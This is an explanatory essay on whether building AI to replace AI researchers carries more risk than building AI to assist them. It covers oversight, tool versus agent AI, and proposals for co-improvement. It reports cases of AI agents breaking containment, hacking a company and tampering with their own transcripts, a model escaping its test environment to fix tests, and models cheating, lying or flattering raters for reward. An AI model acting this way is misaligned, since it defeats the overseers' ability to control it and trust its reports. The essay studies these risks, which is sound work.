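# Building AI to replace AI researchers or to assist them: does the goal change the risk?

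## What it means to replace researchers or to serve them

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, safer or cheaper to run. People did nearly all of it until a few years ago. AI systems now do a growing share, and the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want to automate much more. Some developers want AI that can do the research in place of people, while others in the field want AI that works for researchers and alongside them. They disagree about whether this difference changes the risk.

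### One task, three ways of doing it

A typical piece of AI research is finding a training method that gets the same performance from a language model with less computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides such work into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (mostly writing code and preparing data), running them, and analyzing the results.

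A researcher can do her work with help from an AI assistant. Suppose she suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples before hard ones. She asks the assistant to write some of the code and to look for the bug when the first run crashes. She reads the results herself and decides whether they convince her. When the assistant is down, she can still do the work, but more slowly.

Or she could write a brief and hand it to a group of AI agents, systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal. Overnight the agents generate forty ideas, test them and send back a ranking. She chose the problem and will decide what to do with the results, but she has written no code and run no experiments. AI companies already work like this. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely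 automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments that AI systems run.

An AI system could also work with no brief at all, picking the problem, running the experiments, rating the new method as better and using it to train its successor. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), is an early public demonstration of the research part of this process, though that is far from deciding how a company trains its next model. The system generates ideas, writes and runs the code, analyzes the data, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine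 learning conference.

AI is assistive when it does parts of the work while people choose the questions, judge the results and can manage without it. Replacement, or full automation, means that AI does the whole research process without people, including choosing the questions and judging the results. AI R&D automation is the broader term for AI systems doing any AI research and engineering tasks that people used to do. It comes in degrees. The researcher with the assistant has automated a little of the work, and the researcher with the agents has automated a lot of it.

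Alignment is whether a system pursues what its developers or users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), splits it into goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, and value alignment, which is whether it holds to sound principles when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or the situation is unfamiliar. Oversight is people's ability to see, understand, correct and stop what AI systems do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets.

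### Automation and acceleration

Automation describes who does the work, while acceleration describes how much faster AI capabilities improve than before. More of one does not guarantee more of the other. Suppose agents write the code for the new training method in an hour instead of a week, but the test run still occupies the computers for a month. The researcher has automated most of her own work but saved a little under a fifth of the time.

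Anthropic reports that AI systems write over 80% of its approved code, but outsiders cannot tell from that figure how much sooner its next model will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on what share of their work companies have automated, or on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

Forecasters also treat automating AI research and accelerating AI progress as separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record, gave 8%. Even for a world in which AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects, their estimate was still only 18%.

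Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes two versions from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system autonomously designs its own successor. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies become more productive and the gains compound. Only the maximalist version requires replacing researchers. The prosaic one can run with a person at every step, since a researcher with a good assistant can build a better assistant.

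### The argument that replacement is riskier

The case for treating replacement as a danger of its own has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI research produces the next AI system.
2. If AI does all of the research, people no longer limit its speed.
3. People also no longer understand the research by doing it.
4. They must therefore trust results that they cannot easily check.
5. Errors or bad aims in one system can pass to the systems it helps to build.
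6. So the goal of replacing researchers carries risks that the goal of assisting them does not.

Automated AI R&D differs from most other automated work because its results can improve later AI systems. An AI system that finds a better training method improves whatever its developer trains with that method, whereas a robot that welds car doors does not make the next robot a better welder. This already happens on a small scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model's proposals with automated evaluation and has improved components used in AI training. The paper adds that such improvements are not yet open-ended self-improvement.

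*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is useful on the question of speed because its interviewees do this work. One scientist at a leading company called human time "one massive binding constraint" and expected it to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers. Other limits would remain, since experiments need computers and training runs can take months. Growth models can be used to estimate how much those limits would slow progress.

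In the example, a researcher who spent a week debugging her method would know roughly why it works and where it breaks. She would not learn this from a ranking of forty ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems.

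*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) quantifies the difficulty of checking AI agents' work. If 10,000 agents each produced about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, together they would produce 10 million a second, or close to a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The agents would produce about ten thousand times as much as the people could read.

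The comparison is a little unfair to the readers, because no research director reads everything her staff write, let alone everything they think. She reads their conclusions and questions the ones that look odd. But at such volumes, people would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. On the other hand, Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that developers can monitor agents continuously in a way human employees would not accept.

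The premise about successors has the least evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues fear that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, but the incident they describe illustrates a different danger, agents breaking containment. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation coordinated with one another, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Sarma and colleagues describe a risk to later systems that doesn't require misaligned AI. Research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems that follow.

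Lermen holds that automated research brings risks different in kind from those of research by people. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, name two dangers that overlap with his: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to react. But they expect both dangers to grow with the degree of automation. The argument fits their view better than Lermen's, because the researcher who hands forty experiments to her agents has already given up some control over the speed of the work, some understanding of it and some ability to check it. Full replacement would take away what is left, including the last person who could notice that something had gone wrong.

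Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was not random. The team invited 182 people, partly through personal networks and partly because they had published on the subject, and the more worried ones may well have been more likely to accept. Academics in the group were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

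There are three objections to the conclusion. First, assistance overlaps with replacement, so much that Toner and colleagues decline to draw a clear line between AI that augments researchers and AI that replaces them in parts of the work. Second, assistance alone already speeds progress, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that even partial automation could matter for risk if it changes the pace or direction of development. Third, automated research could also make AI safer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision and found that the agents outperformed human researchers.

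### Stated goals and actual practice

A developer's systems can do more or less of its researchers' work than its stated goal suggests. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher, but Pachocki writes that people must stay part of the improvement process, and according to an account Scribner reports, people at OpenAI still direct the experiments. A company that speaks only of assistance may have handed more work to AI than that word suggests. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that some R&D staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding.

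There will be no obvious day when AI stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognizable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view.

One way to judge whether AI is replacing researchers in practice is to ask what would happen if the people left. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed milestones based on this question, which Cunningham includes in his collection. At "adequacy," AI systems could barely keep the work going by themselves. At "parity," losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the people. At "supremacy," the work would go faster without the people. Past that point, every human check reduces the company's output, whatever its founders intended. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to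 automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

The goal still matters because it affects how a developer treats the steps that humans continue to do. A developer that wants an assistant has a reason to keep results readable and its staff's skills practiced, while one that wants a replacement is more likely to see those steps as work it has yet to automate.

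### Four questions

Four questions show whether a research program replaces researchers or serves them, whatever its developer calls it. The answers below are for a program that searches for a better training method.

| | Person with an AI assistant | AI agents under a person's direction | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work? | The researcher | The researcher sets the problem; the agents pick the experiments | The AI system |
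| Who does it? | The researcher, with help | The agents | The AI system |
| Who can judge it? | The researcher, from her own experiments | The researcher, if she has the time and knowledge to look behind the report | Perhaps only other AI systems |
| Who can stop it? | The researcher, at little cost | The researcher, at the cost of most of the work | Whoever controls the computers, if they notice in time |

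Until recently, choosing looked like the part of research that people would keep longest. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. That is now less certain. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

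The share of research work done by AI is the easiest thing to count, and companies publish figures on it. That share alone is little help in judging risk, because agents might run every experiment while the researcher overseeing them understands all of the experiments or none.

Oversight, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues define it, requires both an understanding of the process and informed control over it. People who can judge the work have the capacity for oversight, but they may not exercise it. A company may employ people who could find the flaw in a new training method, then skip the review to save a week. It may also require a signature from someone who could not have found the flaw.

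Whether people halt a project depends on whether they can judge it well enough to see a reason to, and on how much they need the AI agents doing the work. A company whose staff can no longer do the research themselves can still switch its agents off, but its research then stops while its competitors' continues.

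## The debate over tool AI: does a system built to advise remain an adviser?

One way to keep people in charge of choosing, judging and stopping AI research would be to build AI that only advises them. Such a system, called tool AI, answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals by acting in the world. A tool might tell a researcher which experiment to run next, while an agent would run it. Researchers and writers have argued since 2012 about whether very capable AI can remain a tool. The hopes and fears behind the argument go back to two papers from the 1960s.

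### A partner or a successor

The idea of AI as a partner comes from *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist Licklider (1960). He wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he kept notes on his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, through tasks such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into a common form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he knew that this was a poor sample. Co-improvement, the recent proposal to build AI that does research jointly with people, descends from his idea.

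Licklider also described how such a partnership could fail. In some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did whatever the designers had been unable to automate. He thought the name "humanly extended machines" might suit these systems, because the people were there "more to help than to be helped." He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo people at most thinking, and guessed that it might last 10 years or 500.

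In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make," provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He therefore needed the machine that replaced researchers to be a reliable adviser as well.

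### Advice without action

The proposal that started the modern debate appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend a charity that hoped to make superintelligent AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also asked why the AI needed to pursue goals at all.

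Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He described tools and agents as following two instructions, of which only the second differs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well.

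The first instruction is the same for both kinds of system, so a programmer who can separate it from the second can decide which kind to build. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software allowed this separation, so people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He also thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. Google Maps can be wrong about the traffic, but it has no goal that depends on a driver accepting its route.

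He answered three objections in advance, and his answer on self-improvement bears most directly on AI research. He said developers could put a tool through an improvement process that stops after a fixed number of rounds and produces a new tool. This would automate AI R&D but leave people to decide whether to begin again. He answered the objection that a tool must act to gather data by saying it could work from the data it had and tell people what else to collect and why. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to beat their rivals to power. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security against such people.

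### Can people check the advice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied within months. He objected that both of Karnofsky's instructions are much harder to carry out safely than they sound in English, though he did not rule out a system that only makes plans.

No system can "calculate which action is best" by examining every possible action. It has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what it is supposed to maximize. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position, and they did it by inventing new mathematics and writing new programs. An AI that outdoes people on problems like this would have to do original computer science before it could offer advice, so on this view a good enough adviser on AI research would already be doing AI research.

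Getting a system to "explain the calculation" is no easier. The full explanation of a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Developers could reward the system for explanations that people understand or predictions that turn out to be accurate, but then its score depends on how people react. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

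The example is contrived, and it works only if the developer scores predictions after the patient has read them. The difficulty with explanations is more ordinary, but it is less serious where people can test an answer they do not understand. A laboratory can make a protein and see whether it works, and an AI company can train a small model with a new method and see whether the model learns faster. But the test covers only what the company measures, so a method that speeds up learning and also makes the model's reasoning harder to follow would pass.

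Karnofsky replied in the comments that ordinary software routinely makes complicated calculations usable. He supposed that the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, could see why their program made its recommendations. Yudkowsky had already noted that the winning program blended 107 algorithms. Neither had anything like a modern language model to examine. Such models are closer to Yudkowsky's description, because nobody writes a model's reasoning as a list of steps that a programmer can inspect.

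### What a human step costs

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that even a tool that gives good, clear advice may not stay in use, because incentives favor agents. The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with several steps. If a person's step takes up a share *h* of the total time, then speeding up everything else without limit makes the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example of a trading program, human approval accounts for half of the delay, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the program becomes. For Licklider, whose own thinking took about 15% of his time, the limit would have been a little under seven times.

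The best evidence comes from "advanced chess," in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and people picked among them, and their choices still helped a good deal. By about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The computer had gone from advising to choosing the moves, and people mostly contributed by preparing openings.

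How far this carries over to other work depends on economics. Losing a chess game does little harm, and everyone agrees on who won. Where mistakes are expensive or hard to see, a company may want a person to check the system's decisions before they take effect, and Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change. How much human review slows the work also depends on how long the other steps take. An afternoon of review adds almost nothing to a two-month training run, but it would greatly delay an agent that finishes an experiment every ten minutes. So the pressure to remove people should be strongest in the small, fast experiments that make up much of the daily work of AI research.

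### Does acting make a system learn better?

The other half of Branwen's argument is about learning, and it would hold even if nobody were in a hurry. A system that can choose which examples to learn from needs fewer of them than one that can't. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, to within 1% of the possible range. If it tests temperatures picked at random, it needs on the order of 100 tests. If it can choose, it needs only seven, because it can test the midpoint, discard the half of the range that doesn't contain the failure temperature, and repeat. For toy problems like this one, choosing reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

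Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Systems do better when they can decide which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to compute and which network design to use. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occurred in those games. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can always at least match a tool, because it can refrain from acting when acting doesn't help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when to refrain.

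Branwen has shown that capable systems will search and choose, but not that they need goals outside their task, so his argument proves less about danger than it seems to. Most of the "actions" he describes happen inside a computation. Choosing the next training example is an action in the mathematical sense, but it requires no internet access and no plan for changing the world. Similarly, AlphaGo could play itself indefinitely and affect only a simulated board.

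His case is stronger when the useful information lies outside the computer. A robot cannot learn to grip a cup from a record of random arm movements, because almost none of them end in a grip. It has to try something, see what happens and try again. AI research is similar, because researchers learn whether a training method works by training something with it. A tool could propose each trial and leave a person to run it, as Karnofsky suggested for data. That would work, but slowly, so in research much of the learning argument reduces to the economic one.

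Two further arguments depend on neither speed nor training by trial and error. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, considers a tool that must find the best plan using its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well be one that the tool carries out. The owner can still refuse, but that means rejecting the option the tool rates highest. Branwen's argument concerns prediction. Until he saw GPT-3, an early language model, he had thought the possibility that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could imitate agents well because people pursuing goals had written much of that text.

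### Automating research without a self-improving agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI will automate AI research piece by piece, without needing a system that rewrites itself. Drexler reasons that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. He therefore rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that AI which improves AI would be a single system working on itself.

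Drexler calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services." One service might propose network designs, another test them, and others monitor the finished products and collect user complaints. The improvement is recursive because better services help build better services, but each service is a stable product with a limited job. His example is translation software. Knowing more history and chemistry would make it a better translator, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. A plan to acquire power would not help a system optimized for that task.

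Parts of this already existed in 2019. Researchers had automated the search for training settings, learning rules and network designs. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight "for some time to come."

His view of oversight is more radical than the word "services" suggests. He separates basic research, which produces better algorithms and training methods, from applications, which do things for customers. People would guide the applications closely, because a product that ignores its users' wishes is a bad product. They would monitor basic research from outside, but it could run fast with relatively little human guidance, since its results are only components until somebody builds something with them.

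By the definitions used here, that research loop comes close to replacing researchers, but it contains no agent with goals of its own. Replacing researchers is therefore different from building such an agent. A company could replace researchers with a large set of bounded services, or it could use a single agent with its own goals to assist people who still choose and judge all the work.

Using services instead of agents makes the system itself less likely to work against its developers, but most of the argument that replacing researchers is especially dangerous still applies. A fast loop of services could be as hard to follow and check as a group of agents, and an error or attack in one service could still corrupt the next. Drexler also says that powerful services could help bad actors, or help someone build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid.

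Drexler and Branwen disagree less about the economics than they seem to. Drexler sees little value in self-transforming agents because he thinks services that create new services can do whatever such an agent would do. Branwen thinks customers will always prefer the agent. But Drexler doesn't object to agents sold as products with defined tasks, and a customer who wants a job finished overnight is not asking for software that redesigns itself. Their views are harder to reconcile when an owner wants a system to make money without supervision, in whatever way it can. None of Drexler's services quite replaces such a system. Looking back four years later, he judged that his general model still fitted well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

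### A system that explains instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revive the idea of an AI that only advises and propose a design for one, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Scientist AI would differ from today's systems mainly in its training. Developers train today's language models to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that earn a reward, often because people like them. The paper argues that either kind of training can lead to deception. Scientist AI would instead be trained to explain what people write. An imitator trained on a confident statement in a company's press release learns to write similar statements. Scientist AI would estimate the probability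 that the statement is true, that the company merely believes it, and that the company has a reason to exaggerate.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are enough to design experiments, without an agent trained to seek rewards. The researcher in the earlier example found that a model learns faster from easy examples first, perhaps because the order of difficulty matters, or perhaps because easy examples are just shorter. She could make all the examples the same length and see whether the gain survives. If the system gives each theory 50%, and the gain has a 90% chance of surviving under the first theory and 20% under the second, then a surviving gain raises the first theory to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An experiment whose result is 60% likely under both theories would leave each at 50%. The system can rank experiments in this way without favoring any result, which partly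 answers Branwen's point about choosing data.

The design also addresses the problem in the story of the despairing patient. The system can forecast what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence, so it cannot make a prediction come true by announcing it.

The paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists. It could act as a guardrail on agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set. It could also help researchers design superintelligent AI more safely than agents could, which would involve it in the AI research that Good wanted to hand over.

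Whether the system remains an adviser depends heavily on how well its training works. Bengio and colleagues choose a training objective with a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the system's estimates closer to those probabilities and make the system safer. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power, and any real system would be an approximation. Researchers can check everyday forecasts against events, since about nine in ten of the things rated at 90% should happen. They have no such record for the first superintelligent system, where a wrong estimate would matter most.

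The paper itself raises another objection. Someone could ask Scientist AI what to do to reach a goal, do it, report what happened and ask again, which would turn the adviser into an agent. Karnofsky's separation can be undone, because a programmer who can leave out the instruction to act can also put it back. The paper points to technical guardrails, security and law as ways to prevent this. It also describes the commercial and military competition that pushes developers toward agents, and expresses the hope that a safer way to get many of the same benefits would make international agreement easier, though the system's design cannot secure that political outcome.

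### What coding agents show

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, run it and fix what goes wrong, count against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues, as Branwen did, that companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. When staff delegate their coding to agents, as some at the leading companies do, their role moves from writing the code to writing the brief and judging the result, much as the human role did in advanced chess.

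Karnofsky was largely right on the technical point. A language model produces text, and a separate program carries out the commands in it. The developer can make that program ask for permission before running each command, which turns the agent back into an adviser. The weakness is the person giving permission. Branwen expected people to check a tool's answers less as they used and trusted it more, and someone who has just approved 200 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

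The evidence on whether training makes systems more willful is thinner. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that AI becomes more "driven" as developers train it to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. People arguing for that claim chose these examples, but the examples do show models taking steps nobody had asked for in order to finish a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same on a far larger scale. Neither case shows a goal that outlasts the task, the kind of goal Drexler thought developers could avoid.

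Drexler's picture fits coding agents in one respect, since most do a limited job and then stop. But he imagined many specialized services that could check one another, while a company today may use copies of one general model to write, test and review code. Those copies would share any blind spot the model has.

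## The proposal to build AI that does research with people

Companies that keep building agents could train them to work with researchers instead of doing the research alone. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, want developers to do this. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they call the approach "co-improvement" and argue that it would be faster and safer than building AI that improves itself. Both have also worked on the other approach. Foerster co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced The AI Scientist, and Weston helped develop methods that let language models set their own tasks and reward their own answers.

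### Sharing every stage of the research

In both self-improvement and co-improvement, people build the first system. A self-improving system then continues the research without them, while a co-improving one does each further round with them. The aim is for people to make the AI more capable while it helps them know more and do better research. Weston and Foerster call the intended result "co-superintelligence."

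They want AI to take part in every stage of research. If a researcher suspected that a model learns faster when it sees easy examples first, an AI partner would start by helping her decide whether this is a good question, given where current models fail and what others have tried. Together they would then design a benchmark (a standard test), think of methods, plan the experiments, and write and run the code. Afterwards the AI could sort through thousands of the new model's mistakes, and they would use the patterns it found to choose their next question. The proposal also covers computing systems, scientific writing, turning results into products, and debates among larger groups of people and AIs. It includes safety work, in which people and AI would together develop alignment methods and even the values that models should follow.

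The proposal goes further than assistance, because the AI would share in choosing the questions and judging the results. The list leaves open who decides when the researcher and the AI disagree. The proposal is also meant to keep people necessary to the research, but people can be necessary and still be unable to continue it without AI.

Weston and Foerster do not expect AI to become a good research partner through general training alone. Current models have picked up some of the skills that way, but models got much better at coding after companies worked on it specifically. They therefore call for new benchmarks that measure how well an AI collaborates on research, and for training data and methods that raise the scores. They name the skills to measure but do not supply a benchmark.

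A test for AI that works with people would be harder to build than a test for solo agents. A developer can give a solo agent a problem, leave it running overnight and mark the answer. Testing an AI that works with people requires human participants, who vary in skill and get tired. The developer also has to compare the pair's results with those of the person alone and the AI alone, because otherwise a strong AI could score well even if the person contributed nothing.

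### Faster and safer?

The argument for speed starts from the history of AI. Major advances have often combined new data with a new method. AlexNet, a neural network, learned to recognize what was in pictures by training on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Later, developers collected examples of people following instructions and combined them with training on human ratings. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before each advance, so Weston and Foerster reason that anything that improves research should bring the next advance sooner.

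That is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research, but it doesn't show that a joint team would be faster than AI working alone. To argue that, the paper also claims that people and AI are currently good at different things and that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. Both claims were plausible in December 2025, but either could stop being true. The paper itself predicts that AI will overtake people in more and more respects.

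Weston and Foerster argue that keeping people involved in every round of research is safer because it gives them more chances to notice a problem and change direction. A system told to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. They also think that more capable AI could repair some of its own faults. In their view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards, work partly because models are too limited to recognize them. More speculatively, they suggest that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might help people build provably safe systems.

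The paper reports no experiments testing the proposal. Its best-supported claims are that self-training methods already improve models and that skills improve when developers target them. The claims that matter most to the proposal, that joint research is faster and safer than autonomous research, are conjectures. The safety claim also depends on how people use their chances to intervene, since a researcher can be present for every round and still miss a flaw.

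### Would a partner behave differently?

Training an AI to collaborate would plausibly change its behavior. If an agent is rewarded only for the final result of a task it does alone, asking questions and leaving notes that a person can follow take time and add nothing to its reward. Weston and Foerster list two known problems with models that train on their own output: the models can find ways to score well without doing the intended task, and their reasoning can drift away from human reasoning. If the reward depended on what a person could do with the agent's work, the agent would be rewarded for explaining it clearly.

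But a reward that depends on people also gives the system a reason to influence them. Christiano (2026), who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A research partner trained on its human colleague's ratings could learn to flatter her or to make a weak result sound convincing.

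The developer could instead measure what the researcher has learned. After a month of working with the AI on the order of training examples, the researcher could try to predict, without its help, which of ten new orderings will work best. If her predictions have improved, she has learned something from the partnership. This would test the two-way improvement promised in the proposal, and the AI could not raise her score by flattering her.

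A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on solo research and another on research with people, then give both the same problems to work on with human partners. The experimenters could plant errors in the data for some problems, count how many each team caught, and measure how well the people did later on their own. Weston and Foerster did not run this comparison, so their paper does not show whether the training would make the difference they hope for.

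### When the AI does better alone

Suppose a researcher and her AI partner repeatedly choose the better of two training methods. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so it makes sense to talk it over or run another test. Now suppose a new AI that is right 95% of the time replaces her partner. The two will disagree on 32% of choices, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If the researcher always gets her way, the team does no better than she would alone.

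She could still be useful as a check. Her disagreements would include 70% of the AI's mistakes, so a company that reviewed every disagreement could catch most of those mistakes. But it would have to review nearly a third of all decisions, and the AI would have been right in about nine out of ten of the cases reviewed. She would also catch fewer mistakes if the AI tended to get the same decisions wrong as people do.

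In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, people's choices went from an advantage to a source of errors. People might remain useful in research for longer, because researchers often disagree about what counts as progress. That helps people who choose the goals more than those who carry out the work.

Weston and Foerster believed in December 2025 that there was still time before AI overtook people at AI research. Christiano sounded less confident in November 2026. He expected much faster progress within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research the way it already had mathematics. If he is right, teams of people and AI could lose their advantage before anyone has trained AI to be a good research partner.

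Joint work can be the first stage of self-improvement instead of an alternative to it. According to *2027*, a personal newsletter post and so a weak source, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company's researchers and models were working together on the next models. He described this work, which resembles co-improvement, as getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. The Meta proposal also predicts that successful co-improvement will produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, though it calls for people always to remain a necessary part of decisions. Once the AI can improve itself, people will be necessary only if someone requires their involvement.

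Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubted that this would happen. In his newsletter, *Import AI 437*, he called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He asked whether the two researchers were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" and answered, "Perhaps." He was describing anxious researchers more than making an argument, and his company is automating its own research. Still, the chess example and the arithmetic support his doubt. People will stay in the research for a while because they improve the results, but after that someone will have to decide to keep them there and accept worse results.

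### The case for self-improving AI

Jeff Clune has chosen the other route. He co-wrote the first AI Scientist paper with Foerster and others, and later co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the dangers and takes them extremely seriously, but he gives three reasons for going ahead.

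His first argument is that the benefits should outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and protect the environment, and people are dying of leukemia and Alzheimer's now. But this compares having superintelligence with not having it. Weston and Foerster want superintelligence too, so the argument favors Clune's route over theirs only if his gets there sooner or more reliably. If it does, every year that people spend keeping themselves involved in the research harms patients who are waiting for cures.

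Clune also argues that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have worked on Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many kinds of hostile prompts to find a model's weak points, and on a system that searches models for unexpected abilities. Methods like these can run far more tests than human testers can. But they are useful whether a developer aims to replace researchers or assist them, because a team of people and AI could run the same searches and decide together what to fix.

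The argument that self-improving AI is inevitable does separate the two routes. If somebody will build it anyway, careful researchers who stay away leave the work to people who care less about safety. But even if it is inevitable, its date may not be fixed, and a new company that succeeds may bring that date forward, leaving less time for the safety work Clune wants. Believing that self-improving AI is inevitable can also make it more likely, because each developer that joins for that reason gives the next one more reason to join.

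### What people would lose

Some objections to automated science would stand even if the AI were perfectly safe. *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports one from Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, who is concerned that systems that generate hypotheses and read the scientific literature put the future role of human researchers in question. Research is one way people decide what they want to know and take part in finding it out. If AI did all the research, and did it well, people could get the answers but lose that part of their lives.

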